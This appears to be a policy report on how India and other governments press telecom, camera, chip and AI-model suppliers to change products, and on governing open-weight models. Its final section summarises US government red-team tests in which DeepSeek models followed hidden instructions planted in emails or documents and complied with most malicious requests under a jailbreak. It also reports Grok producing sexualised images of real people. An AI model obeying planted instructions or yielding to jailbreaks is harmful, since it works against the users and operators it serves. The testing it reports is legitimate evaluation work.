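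India has been stricter about who makes telecom equipment than about how secure it is. Laboratories were supposed to certify the security of internet routers and home Wi-Fi equipment from October 2024. To avoid disrupting sales, the government instead let manufacturers declare that their products met most of the requirements, and it has extended this arrangement for two years from January 2026 (Department of Telecommunications, 2026). Germany relied on similar declarations from Huawei until 2024. The Department of Telecommunications is still adding products to the testing regime, and in December 2026 it asked for comments on draft security standards for the gateways that connect sensors and other devices to networks (Kumar, 2026).

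### Cameras and their source code

The Indian government told parliament in 2021 that government institutions had about a million cameras from Chinese companies, and that some video went to servers abroad. In April 2024 the IT ministry made security requirements compulsory for closed-circuit cameras (Khaitan & Co's *Sharper Watch* (2024)). The requirements had begun as terms for government purchases, and the ministry extended them to every internet-connected camera sold in India, according to Counterpoint Research's *CCTV firms brace for disruption as India tightens regulations*. The ministry postponed the deadline once, from October 2024 to April 2025, and gave traders until 31 March 2026 to sell imported stock (The Week's *CCTV companies to sell only made-in-India products from Apr 1* (2026)).

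India's rules for surveillance cameras require tamper-proof cases, encryption and protection against malware. Manufacturers have to run software tools on their source code and give the results to a government laboratory. If a camera communicates through the maker's own protocol instead of a standard one such as Wi-Fi, the laboratory can ask for the code itself. Indian officials can also inspect factories abroad. These details come from Reuters' review of meeting records and company emails, published in Aaj TV's *India’s alarm over Chinese spying rocks the surveillance industry* (2025).

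On 3 April 2025 officials met 17 manufacturers, including Bosch, Honeywell, Motorola Solutions and Xiaomi. Many said they weren't ready and asked for a delay. The government refused, saying the policy dealt with "a genuine security issue". The South Korean company Hanwha warned that the industry would lose millions of dollars. The Indian arm of Infinova, a Chinese manufacturer, complained about having to share source code, undergo repeated factory audits, and retest a camera after each software update.

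Some of their complaints were reasonable. The testing directorate, STQC, had laboratories that could handle 28 applications at once, each covering up to ten models, or at most 280 models in an industry with about 6,000. By 28 May 2025 it had completed 35 applications, only one of them from a foreign company, and 342 were pending. The ministry had said it might accredit more laboratories. By March 2026 it had certified 507 models, according to Zee Business' *India to bar China-linked smart CCTV cameras from April 1*.

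China's foreign ministry objected that India was stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies. The camera rules have no clause about neighbouring countries, but STQC's *Guidance on Supply Chain Security Aspects* (2024) tells laboratories to verify that a camera's main chip and firmware don't come from a country that shares a land border with India. A Chinese camera could therefore pass every technical test and still be refused certification. The government hasn't announced a ban (Asianet Newsable's *New CCTV rules in India explained*), but industry executives told The Economic Times that it was refusing to certify Hikvision, Dahua and TP-Link, and any camera with a Chinese chipset (Free Press Journal's *India's New CCTV Component Norms May End Chinese Presence From Market*).

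The rule changed some products. Business Standard's *Homegrown firms rush to fill network camera gap as Chinese players blocked* (2026) reports that manufacturers moved their purchases of camera chips from China to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Singapore. These chips make up 25–35% of the cost of a camera's materials, so this was a substantial change, and companies made it to stay in the Indian market.

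Enforcement has been much weaker. In October 2026 a report found that more than 700 of about 770 internet camera listings on Amazon and Flipkart, India's two big online shops, were for models missing from the public database of approved products. Both companies began reviewing their listings (Hindustan Times, *Amazon, Flipkart review CCTV camera listings on selling platforms in India* (2026)). The next month, intelligence officials warned that some cameras sold under Indian brands still contained Chinese processors and firmware (Singh, *Intelligence Agencies Flag Security Risks In 'Made In India' CCTV Cameras*). Those cameras may predate the rule, but if they don't, the laboratories missed what STQC had told them to look for.

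### Smartphones, laptops and servers

Reuters reported in January 2026 that India was considering similar terms for smartphones, which would make security standards the government drafted in 2023 legally binding. Indian laboratories would check phone makers' security claims by reviewing their source code. According to Storyboard18's *India's push for tighter smartphone security* (2026), companies would also have to notify the authorities about major software updates. Other proposals would require phones to scan for malware and keep detailed logs for a year.

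Apple, Samsung, Google and Xiaomi opposed the plan through their industry association, MAIT. In a confidential reply, MAIT said that source code review was "not possible" because of secrecy and privacy, and that major countries in Europe, North America and elsewhere did not require it (Dawn's *India proposes requiring smartphone makers to share source code with govt*). It added that security patches often have to go out too quickly for companies to notify the government first. MAIT asked the ministry to drop the plan.

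*India's Digital Shield* (Bhushan, 2026) reported that the IT ministry then denied it was asking for source code and described the talks as routine consultation. The denial is hard to reconcile with the documents Reuters saw, but it suggests that the ministry didn't want to defend the idea in public. The ministry doesn't appear to have made source code review compulsory since.

A month earlier the government had withdrawn an order to install a state-run safety app on every new phone. Financial Express' *Govt seeks source code* (2026) contrasts this with the camera rules, which the government kept despite the lobbying. The app failed largely because Indians feared the state would use it to watch them, and only partly because suppliers resisted.

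India has dropped or loosened security requirements under foreign pressure before. In 2010 it told telecom vendors to place their source code with a third party, but dropped the demand the following year after foreign governments and companies objected. In August 2023 it announced that importers would need a licence for laptops, tablets and servers, partly on security grounds. American officials lobbied against the plan, and India replaced the licence with a registration system that has let imports continue. The licensing case is closest to AI, because data centres install AI chips in servers.

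### What India asks of AI computing suppliers

The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, includes a programme to give researchers, start-ups and public bodies cheap computing power. The government signs up companies that own the chips, an arrangement called empanelment, and pays up to 40% of the cost when eligible users rent them.

The main terms are about price. Bidders compete to offer the lowest rate in each category of chip, and successful bidders are approved as suppliers for 36 months, which can be extended by 12 (IndiaAI (2025)). Under the tender, IndiaAI can also reopen prices every quarter, when a company's new offer can be "same or lower" than the lowest existing rate, according to Inc42's *Reliance Jio, Other GPU L1 Bidders In IndiaAI Mission To Get Workloads*. Entrepreneur India reported that an early version of the tender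 also took account of data localisation, the requirement to keep data in the country.

Having many bidders has helped India get lower prices, as the bargaining example would predict, but this benefit has limits. Nine companies qualified for the technical stage of the fourth round, and bidders complained that costs were rising and that the contracts were too short to justify large investments (*Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*).

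The bidders are mostly Indian companies that rent out American chips. The first round offered processors from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Amazon, so bidders were competing to supply hardware from a single country. The contracts bind the companies that run the data centres, not Nvidia. If IndiaAI wanted to know how Nvidia secures the software on its chips, it would have to ask Nvidia separately or make the Indian companies ask, and each of them has far less bargaining power than Nvidia.

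One bidder, Yotta, offered 17,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the fourth round. If a B300 has roughly the total processing performance of a GB300, this offer alone comes to about

17,000 × 60,000 ≈ 1 billion TPP.

This is more than the basic three-year limit for India under the abandoned three-tier rule. India faces no such limit now, but Washington could change the rules again.

India has imposed security terms on cloud companies through general law. In April 2022 its computer emergency agency, CERT-In, ordered companies to report security incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours of noticing them. It also told data centres and cloud providers to keep records of their customers for five years. American and international business groups objected that six hours was too short. The agency gave smaller firms more time to comply but kept the six-hour deadline, and the large American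 cloud companies stayed. Several foreign VPN providers, whose services hide users' identities, removed their Indian servers to avoid keeping the records. The order shows that India can make American companies accept a burdensome security duty when they already have large businesses there. It covers attacks on a system, so it would not apply if a model gave a user dangerous instructions.

### DeepSeek on Indian servers

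On 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers to address privacy concerns. Within about a week, Yotta launched a chatbot that ran DeepSeek's model in a data centre near Mumbai.

India welcomed DeepSeek's model even though it had banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps after the border clash. An operator in Mumbai can run a downloaded copy without sending users' questions to China. India didn't have to negotiate with DeepSeek, so DeepSeek made it no promises about how the model would behave or about fixing its faults.

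India was more cautious about the hosted versions. The day before Vaishnaw's announcement, the finance ministry told its staff to avoid AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices because the tools could expose confidential documents. The instruction treated the American and Chinese services alike, since both would send government data to a foreign company. It restricted officials but placed no requirements on OpenAI or DeepSeek.

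### Voluntary rules for models

India came closest to a compulsory safety check in March 2024, when the IT ministry advised large platforms to get the government's permission before offering AI models that were unreliable or not fully tested. Start-ups and investors protested, and two weeks later the ministry replaced the advice with a version that no longer told platforms to get permission but still asked them to label unreliable output. Since February 2026 India has required online platforms to label synthetic images, audio and video.

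The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the ministry published in November 2025, recommend against a separate AI law for now. They propose a national database of AI incidents, voluntary commitments by companies, and more work by India's AI Safety Institute. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". At India's AI summit in February 2026, leading American and Indian developers agreed to share aggregate statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Better tests in Hindi or Tamil could reveal failures that English tests miss. But the commitments were voluntary and didn't require companies to withhold models that performed badly.

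India joined Pax Silica during the same summit. The declaration's aim of using only "trusted" networks required little change from India, because its own rule already kept Huawei and ZTE out of 5G. A joint statement on trade with the United States earlier that month may matter more, because it could make it harder for India to extend its camera tests to American AI hardware. In it, India agreed to remove restrictive import licensing for American information technology and to consider accepting American or international testing standards in some sectors. The two countries also said they expected to trade more AI chips.

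### Why cameras and not chips

| Product | What India asked for | Alternatives if suppliers refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom equipment | Disclosure of owners and components | Vendors from Sweden, Finland, South Korea and India | Kept |
| Cameras | Laboratory tests, and sometimes source code | Strong Indian manufacturers | Kept, with weak enforcement |
| Smartphones | Review of source code | Almost no Indian brands of any size | No known requirement |
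| Laptops and servers | Import licences | Few products made entirely in India | Reduced to registration |
| Cloud services | Incident reports within six hours | Smaller Indian companies | Kept |
| AI chips | No known security tests | None at scale | None |
| AI models | Government permission, then labels | Many American, Chinese and Indian models | Permission dropped, labels kept |

Market size doesn't explain these results well. India has nearly 750 million smartphone users, but it won weaker security terms from phone makers than from camera makers, who sold about $3.5 billion of cameras there in 2024. A large market gives suppliers a reason to negotiate, but a government's threat to exclude them is credible only if buyers can do without them.

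Indian buyers could do without foreign cameras. Krishnan (2026), in *Blocking with One Hand, Incentivizing with the Other*, explains that cameras are fairly simple products, switching costs are low, and customers don't care much about brands. Indian companies could write their own firmware and replace Chinese chips with Taiwanese ones. CP Plus, an Indian brand, already had 48% of the camera market in 2025, against 30% for Hikvision and Dahua together. By contrast, Xiaomi, Samsung and Apple together had 39% of the smartphone market, and other foreign brands had most of the rest.

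The substitutes can be foreign too. Airtel built its 5G network with Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung, and only Reliance Jio, the largest operator, developed much of its own equipment. But local manufacturers give the government a domestic ally. Indian industry groups had long asked for the camera rules, according to Digital Terminal's *MeitY announces amendment to CRO for CCTV, includes essential security parameters*. No Indian company makes a competitive AI chip, so the country's AI industry would probably oppose any test that delayed a shipment from Nvidia.

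Excluding China also made the terms easier to impose on everyone else. Ericsson had to reveal its shareholders and suppliers, but it faced less competition. A vendor whose components came partly from China told Das Gupta that the rule didn't specify how much Chinese content was too much, yet the large Western and South Korean vendors still applied. India could not offer Nvidia the same benefit, because Nvidia has hardly any Chinese competition there. India also can't plausibly threaten to buy Huawei's AI chips after shutting the company out of its networks. This loses India little leverage for now, since Huawei has so few chips to export.

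India's dependence on American chips constrains it more than any of this. If India demanded source code or factory inspections from Nvidia, Nvidia could sell the same chips elsewhere, and the American government could restore the licence requirement it has just removed. India's experience with laptops and servers suggests that Washington would object even to milder terms.

With AI models, however, India has asked for less than it probably could get. In late 2025 OpenAI offered Indian users a free year of one of its paid ChatGPT plans, and Google gave Reliance Jio customers 18 free months of its paid AI Pro plan. Companies that give away products to win users have a reason to accept some conditions. India can also host Chinese models itself or use Indian ones, such as those that Sarvam AI trained on computing power subsidised by the IndiaAI Mission. It could require independent testing of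 any hosted chatbot with more than, say, ten million Indian users, and suppliers would find that hard to refuse if the tests were quick and the same for all of them. The main obstacle is that the government doesn't seem to want such a rule, since its guidelines favour voluntary commitments and it fears slowing down Indian developers too.

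## When have governments made AI suppliers change a product?

India has asked little of the companies that sell it AI models, but some other governments have asked for more and got it. Since 2023, chatbot companies have added warnings, privacy settings and image filters, usually within a few months of a regulator's objection. The governments won these changes by blocking a service or using their legal powers, not through purchase contracts. Most of the changes affected only what users in one country saw and did not change the model itself.

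### DeepSeek in South Korea

DeepSeek released its chatbot in South Korea on 15 January 2025. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), found that the app was sending what users typed, without their consent, to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. The PIPC recommended suspending the app. DeepSeek admitted that it had given too little thought to Korean privacy law (Fortune, 2025), and the app left Korean app stores on 15 February. People who had already installed it could keep using it, so DeepSeek stopped gaining users there but probably lost few.

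*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes what DeepSeek did after downloads stopped in South Korea. In March it let Korean users keep their prompts out of its training data and submitted a privacy policy in Korean. It deleted a line about recording "keystroke patterns", saying it had never collected them. On 10 April it stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine. It also began checking users' ages. It had previously claimed to collect no data from children under 14 but had not asked users their age, according to RFA's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). Downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after they had stopped.

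The PIPC confirmed that the transfers to Volcano Engine had ended. It had told DeepSeek to delete the prompts sent there, but an official said the PIPC had not yet verified the deletion when downloads resumed, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The PIPC required a report within 60 days and planned follow-up inspections at least twice a year, according to Christakis and Raj. It closed the case in November 2025, but it is unclear whether anyone confirmed the deletion.

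### DeepSeek in Europe

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian stores, and was not subject to EU privacy law. The Garante found that the website still worked for registered users, and on 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data (Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025)). The ban was still in force a year later, and Garante privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026) does not report that it was lifted.

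DeepSeek did comply with another European regulator when doing so was cheap. In May 2025 Greece ordered it to appoint a representative in the EU, and it hired a Vienna firm within a week. The same month Berlin's data protection commissioner asked it to remove its app from German stores, stop sending data to China or bring the transfers into line with EU law. DeepSeek did none of these. The commissioner then notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content, but neither company removed it. A representative costs a modest fee, while keeping European data out of China would require DeepSeek to run the service somewhere else.

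Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, had more success than the Garante. It opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek barely warned users about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. In January 2026 it announced that it had closed the case in return for binding commitments (Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026)). DeepSeek had 90 days to put a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box, add further warnings for legal, medical and financial questions, and translate its terms of use. Mistral and the maker of NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots, made similar commitments, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026).

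DeepSeek also promised the AGCM that it would reduce the hallucinations themselves by filtering training data more carefully, training its models further on specialised questions and answers, and letting them consult reliable outside sources. Governments rarely obtain promises about how a foreign developer trains its models, but this one is probably worth less than it sounds. According to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, DeepSeek had already told the AGCM that it was continually improving its training data. Every developer wants fewer errors anyway, and the published terms don't seem to include a target. An official can check a banner by opening the website, but would struggle to show that a later model made fewer mistakes because of the promise.

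### Why DeepSeek treated the two countries differently

Christakis and Raj offer three explanations. The first is that the PIPC was known for severe penalties. It had recently dealt with Kakao Pay, a Korean payment company that sent data about all its users to China's Alipay without their consent. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the regulator used that breach to justify ordering the deletion of an AI model. DeepSeek therefore had good reason to fear the same order.

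The second difference is that South Korea requires foreign companies with a local business to name that business as their representative, while the EU lets them hire an agent. But South Korea tightened this rule only in April 2025, after DeepSeek had appointed a representative and made most of its changes, so this difference can't explain much.

The third is that DeepSeek cared more about South Korea. The PIPC's chair, Ko Hak-soo, said in March 2025 that the company considered the Korean market important (Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee* (2025)). This fits the bargaining example, where a supplier accepts a burdensome term only if it needs the sale. But companies tend to tell regulators that their market is important, and the app had only about 50,000 daily users in South Korea.

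DeepSeek may also have been overwhelmed, as it reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and faced investigations in about a dozen countries at once. The regulators' methods differed too, since the PIPC negotiated for weeks while the Garante imposed its ban within two days. But a quick ban can still lead a supplier to change its product. The Garante also banned ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users, added privacy notices and an opt-out from training, and restored access in about four weeks. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 for its earlier conduct, and OpenAI appealed.

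### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into his social network X. From late December 2025, users told it to turn photographs of women, and some children, into sexualised images. Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI two notices in early January asking for safeguards, and judged that their replies relied too much on users reporting abuse. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia blocked it the next day.

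X had already limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying customers. On 14 January it said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing for any user. It also said it would block people from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, saying it had confirmed the new safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February after X sent a letter listing its measures, but warned that it could block Grok again. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in late January still got sexualised images from most of their requests, even when they said the people shown had not agreed.

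Indonesia and Malaysia were the first to block Grok, but their blocks may not have been the main reason for the restrictions X introduced. Britain's communications regulator, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another on the day X announced the restrictions. The maximum British fine would cost X far more than losing Grok's Indonesian and Malaysian users for a few weeks.

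The EU later adopted a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content depicting people without their consent (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The ban applies to every supplier in the EU, whereas Indonesia and Malaysia blocked only Grok.

### China's questions about Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker AI chip, for China to comply with American export rules. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said that Washington would let it resume sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain the risk of backdoors in the chip and submit evidence. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for chips that report their location, so it was questioning Nvidia about something the American government might demand, not a fault that anyone had found.

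Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote off-switches, and argued that building them in would help hackers. China published no evidence of a backdoor. In August, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to stop work on the chip. Nvidia isn't known to have changed it. That December, Nvidia said it was developing optional software that could locate a customer's chips, which is closer to what Washington wanted than what Beijing wanted.

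China had a partial substitute in Huawei's chips, and Nvidia badly wanted the Chinese market, so going by the bargaining example, China should have been well placed to get a concession. But Nvidia could hardly have provided what China asked for, because it is hard to prove that a chip with billions of transistors contains no hidden function. China may not have wanted a fixed H20 either. It was trying to build up its own chip industry, and a security warning gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei.

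### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act goes further than any of these demands because it covers how developers build and test their models. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

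Developers can show that they comply with the law by signing a voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. No Chinese developer was on that first list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show compliance some other way.

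The EU couldn't enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. The office can also restrict access to a model, and the Commission can fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

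The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most powerful models (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler, who founded the Vienna firm that represents DeepSeek in the EU, says supervision before August was very cooperative. More than 30 companies received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (2026). Some questions were about safety, while others, about copyright and transparency, went especially to companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the office or had not published a summary of their training data. The Commission is not known to have fined a developer or ordered a model off the market by early December.

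Enforcement has therefore begun, which counts somewhat against Leicht's view that Europe would back down. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but it kept the date for general-purpose models. The EU's capacity to check developers' answers is a bigger worry. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while Britain's centre in Banbury had 39 staff for Huawei alone. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the law, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post.

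Developers can also respond to European pressure by withholding products. In June 2024 Ireland's privacy regulator asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' posts, and Meta did. The next month Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Meta resumed the training in 2025 after offering Europeans a way to object, but its licence for the Llama 4 models, released that year, still excluded people and companies based in the EU.

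### Nine cases compared

| Case | Demand | Tool | Response | Time | Checked? | Usable rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT (2023) | Privacy notices, training opt-out, age checks | Ban | OpenAI left, made changes and returned | About 4 weeks | The regulator accepted the changes | Barely |
| Ireland, Meta (2024) | Delay training on Europeans' posts | Request from the privacy regulator | Training paused, then new models withheld | Days to pause; resumed after about a year | Little public evidence | Yes |
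| South Korea, DeepSeek (2025) | End transfers of prompts, add an opt-out and age checks | Recommended suspension | Most changes made | About 10 weeks | Partly | Yes |
| Italy, DeepSeek's privacy practices (2025) | Explain its use of data and obey EU law | Ban | App withdrawn, EU law rejected | No settlement known | No settlement to check | Yes |
| Berlin, DeepSeek (2025) | Remove the app or obey EU law | Request, then notices to app stores | Refused | No result | Nothing to check | Yes |
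| Italy, DeepSeek's false answers (2025) | Warn users | Consumer-law case | Warnings, and a promise of better training | 6 months, plus 90 days to act | Easy for the warnings, hard for the training | Yes |
| China, Nvidia H20 (2025) | Show that the chip has no backdoor | Summons, then pressure on buyers | Denied, with no known change | No result | No public inspection | Partly |
| Indonesia and Malaysia, Grok (2026) | Stop sexualised images of real people | Block | New filters | 22 and 12 days | By the regulators, though journalists still got images | Yes |
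| EU, general-purpose models (since 2025) | Documents, safety tests, incident reports | Law with fines | Many American developers signed the code; Meta refused | A year before enforcement began | Only just starting | Yes |

Whether a government had a usable rival to turn to doesn't predict whether it got a change. Seven of the nine cases had one, including South Korea's success and Berlin's failure. Italy got changes to ChatGPT in four weeks despite having hardly any substitute, since Microsoft's chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology and Google had not yet opened its own in the EU. China had a partial substitute for the H20 chip and got no known change.

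A rival product probably makes a ban easier to impose. Indonesians who lost Grok could use ChatGPT or Gemini the same day, so blocking it caused their government little trouble. But those rivals are American, like Grok, so competition among American chatbots might have been enough to make the ban easier. None of these governments is known to have threatened to replace an American supplier with a Chinese one, or the reverse, except that China steered its own companies towards domestic chips.

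The burden a demand placed on the supplier fits the results better. Suppliers agreed to warnings, notices, filters and a local representative, but resisted moving data out of China or changing a chip. Several of the governments that succeeded had also shown that they would block a service or impose a severe penalty. Willingness to block wasn't always enough, since DeepSeek chose to leave Italy's app stores rather than comply.

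### Why the cases can't settle the cause

These cases are public because regulators announced them. When a company quietly fixes a problem after a phone call from a regulator, or never launches in a country with strict rules, the public doesn't hear about it. A government that expects a company to refuse a larger change may also ask only for a banner, and getting the banner looks like a success.

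The cases also influenced one another. Italy had already banned DeepSeek by the time South Korea negotiated with the company. Several governments acted against Grok within days, and X doesn't appear to have said which of them influenced it. Four of the nine cases involve DeepSeek, so they may reflect one young company more than Chinese suppliers in general.

Nine cases are too few to distinguish between at least four plausible causes: the availability of a rival supplier, the cost of complying, the importance of the market and the severity of the penalty. A better test would compare governments that made the same demand of the same company and differed mainly in whether they had a substitute. DeepSeek's dealings with South Korea and Italy come closest, but both countries could easily do without its chatbot, so these cases can't show how much having a rival supplier helps.

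### Changes for one country and changes for everyone

Most of the successful demands concerned the software around a model. A company can show a warning to visitors from Italy, or refuse certain images in Malaysia, without changing the model it uses everywhere else. Such changes are cheap and quick, and regulators can often check them from their own computers. A company can also limit them to one country. DeepSeek built its training opt-out for Koreans in March 2025, and Europeans still didn't have it in January 2026, although offering it to them would presumably have cost very little. By contrast, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training in April 2023.

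Requirements on training and testing are different because developers usually sell the same model in every country. If a government makes a developer remove dangerous knowledge from a model, people everywhere get the altered version unless the developer pays to maintain two versions. This makes the demand far more burdensome for the developer, as the precedent does in the bargaining example. South Korea did order a model deleted in the Kakao Pay case, but it scored Kakao Pay's own customers, so deleting it affected few people elsewhere.

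Only the EU, with a market of about 450 million people, has made worldwide practices like these a legal duty for foreign developers. It is hard to say how much the law has changed what developers do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their own rules for testing dangerous abilities before the code existed, and its safety chapter drew heavily on such rules. The clearest additions are the duties to report to the AI Office and to let it check compliance. A stronger test of the EU's influence will come if the office finds a fault in a model and orders a correction. The developer could then fix the model for everyone, make a weaker version for Europe or, as Meta did, keep the product out of the EU.

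## What can a government require of an open-weight model?

When a regulator finds a fault in a hosted model, the developer can correct it for every user at once. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model, because the developer can't reach the copies people have downloaded. A government can still test such a model, repair some of its faults and set rules for the organisations that run it. But it usually can't require anything of the developer, who may not know the government is using the model.

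### What changes with a download

Suppose a health ministry wants to summarise patient records with a model from Z.ai, the name Zhipu uses outside China. The ministry can download the model's parameters, called weights, from Hugging Face and run the model on its own servers, so the records never leave the building. Its engineers can test the model for as long as they like without asking Z.ai, and the model won't change while they work. They can also fine-tune it, training it further on examples they choose, to improve its medical vocabulary or change what it refuses to do. The ministry can keep using the model for as long as it has chips to run it.

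The chips are the expensive part. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released on 23 November 2026, builds on a model with 750 billion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At one byte per parameter, that model takes up 750 gigabytes, so the ministry needs at least six Nvidia H200s, which hold 141 gigabytes each, to load it. Z.ai's delayed flagship, GLM-5.5, has roughly 3 trillion parameters and would need 22.

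*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes how Chinese legal scholars think a state benefits from holding a model's weights. They reason that a ministry using a foreign hosted model sends its data abroad, can't inspect the model and may lose the service at any time. A domestic hosted model keeps the data at home and allows inspection, but its owner can still cut the ministry off. Only a ministry that holds the weights avoids that risk. The scholars were considering China's own government, but their reasoning applies equally to Kenya or Brazil.

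In return, the ministry gives up any claim on the developer. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, a common licence that provides software "as is" and excludes liability. If the ministry finds that its model gives dangerous advice about doses, it can write to the developer, but no contract obliges the developer to reply. South Korea could get DeepSeek to change its app because DeepSeek ran the service itself.

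A government probably has its best chance of getting a developer to change an open-weight model before the weights are published. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. British and American government evaluators released a joint assessment on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have changed K3 for everyone, but neither government appears to have asked it to.

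### Whom a government can still bind

Once a model's weights are public, a state has to aim its rules at the organisations that run the model. The short-term rental company Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both told congressional investigators that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no agreement with one. Alibaba would therefore lose no revenue if Washington barred Airbnb from using Qwen, so threatening a ban gives Washington little hold over Alibaba. But Airbnb has to obey American law, and a regulator could make it test the model or report failures.

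A regulator first has to know which model a company is running. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding product on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that investigators want an "AI bill of materials" to help buyers find out which models a product contains and where they came from. Any government could make such a list a condition of sale, whatever its view of China.

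The EU's AI Act also tries to regulate the developer, with some gaps. It excuses developers of freely licensed open models from much of the paperwork unless the model is among the most powerful. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so the duties usually stay with the original developer. If that developer is in Beijing or Hangzhou, European officials may find it hard to enforce them.

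A state has the most control over its own purchases. The U.S. Department of Commerce says that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has an agreement with the federal purchasing agency to support evaluation during procurement.

| How the state gets the model | Whom it can bind | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads it and runs it | Its own officials | Tests before use, filters, limits on what the model can access |
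| Hires a company to host it | The host, by contract | The same, plus incident reports and no change of version without notice |
| Lets private companies use it | Those companies, by law | Disclosure of the base model, testing, incident reports |
| Commissions a version from the developer | The developer, by contract | Work on the model itself, including safety training and repairs |

A commission, such as Humain's order for humain-m3, gives the buyer leverage that a download does not, because the developer wants the payment. A ministry could order a much smaller model and withhold the last instalment until the developer had fixed any problems the ministry found in testing. The price may be modest, since further training costs far less than building a model from scratch. But the ministry would lose some of the independence that made the download attractive, because it would again rely on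 a foreign company and on that company's government allowing the work.

### What government tests of Chinese models found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has published the most detailed tests. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The American models solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

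DeepSeek did worse on security. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow them. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading claims that favour the Chinese Communist Party as the American models did.

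In the announcement by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His department also promotes American AI exports, so a foreign buyer had good reason to want a second opinion.

Later test results were more mixed. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), no publicly known hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as American hosted ones. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but never refused on ten tasks that asked for working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

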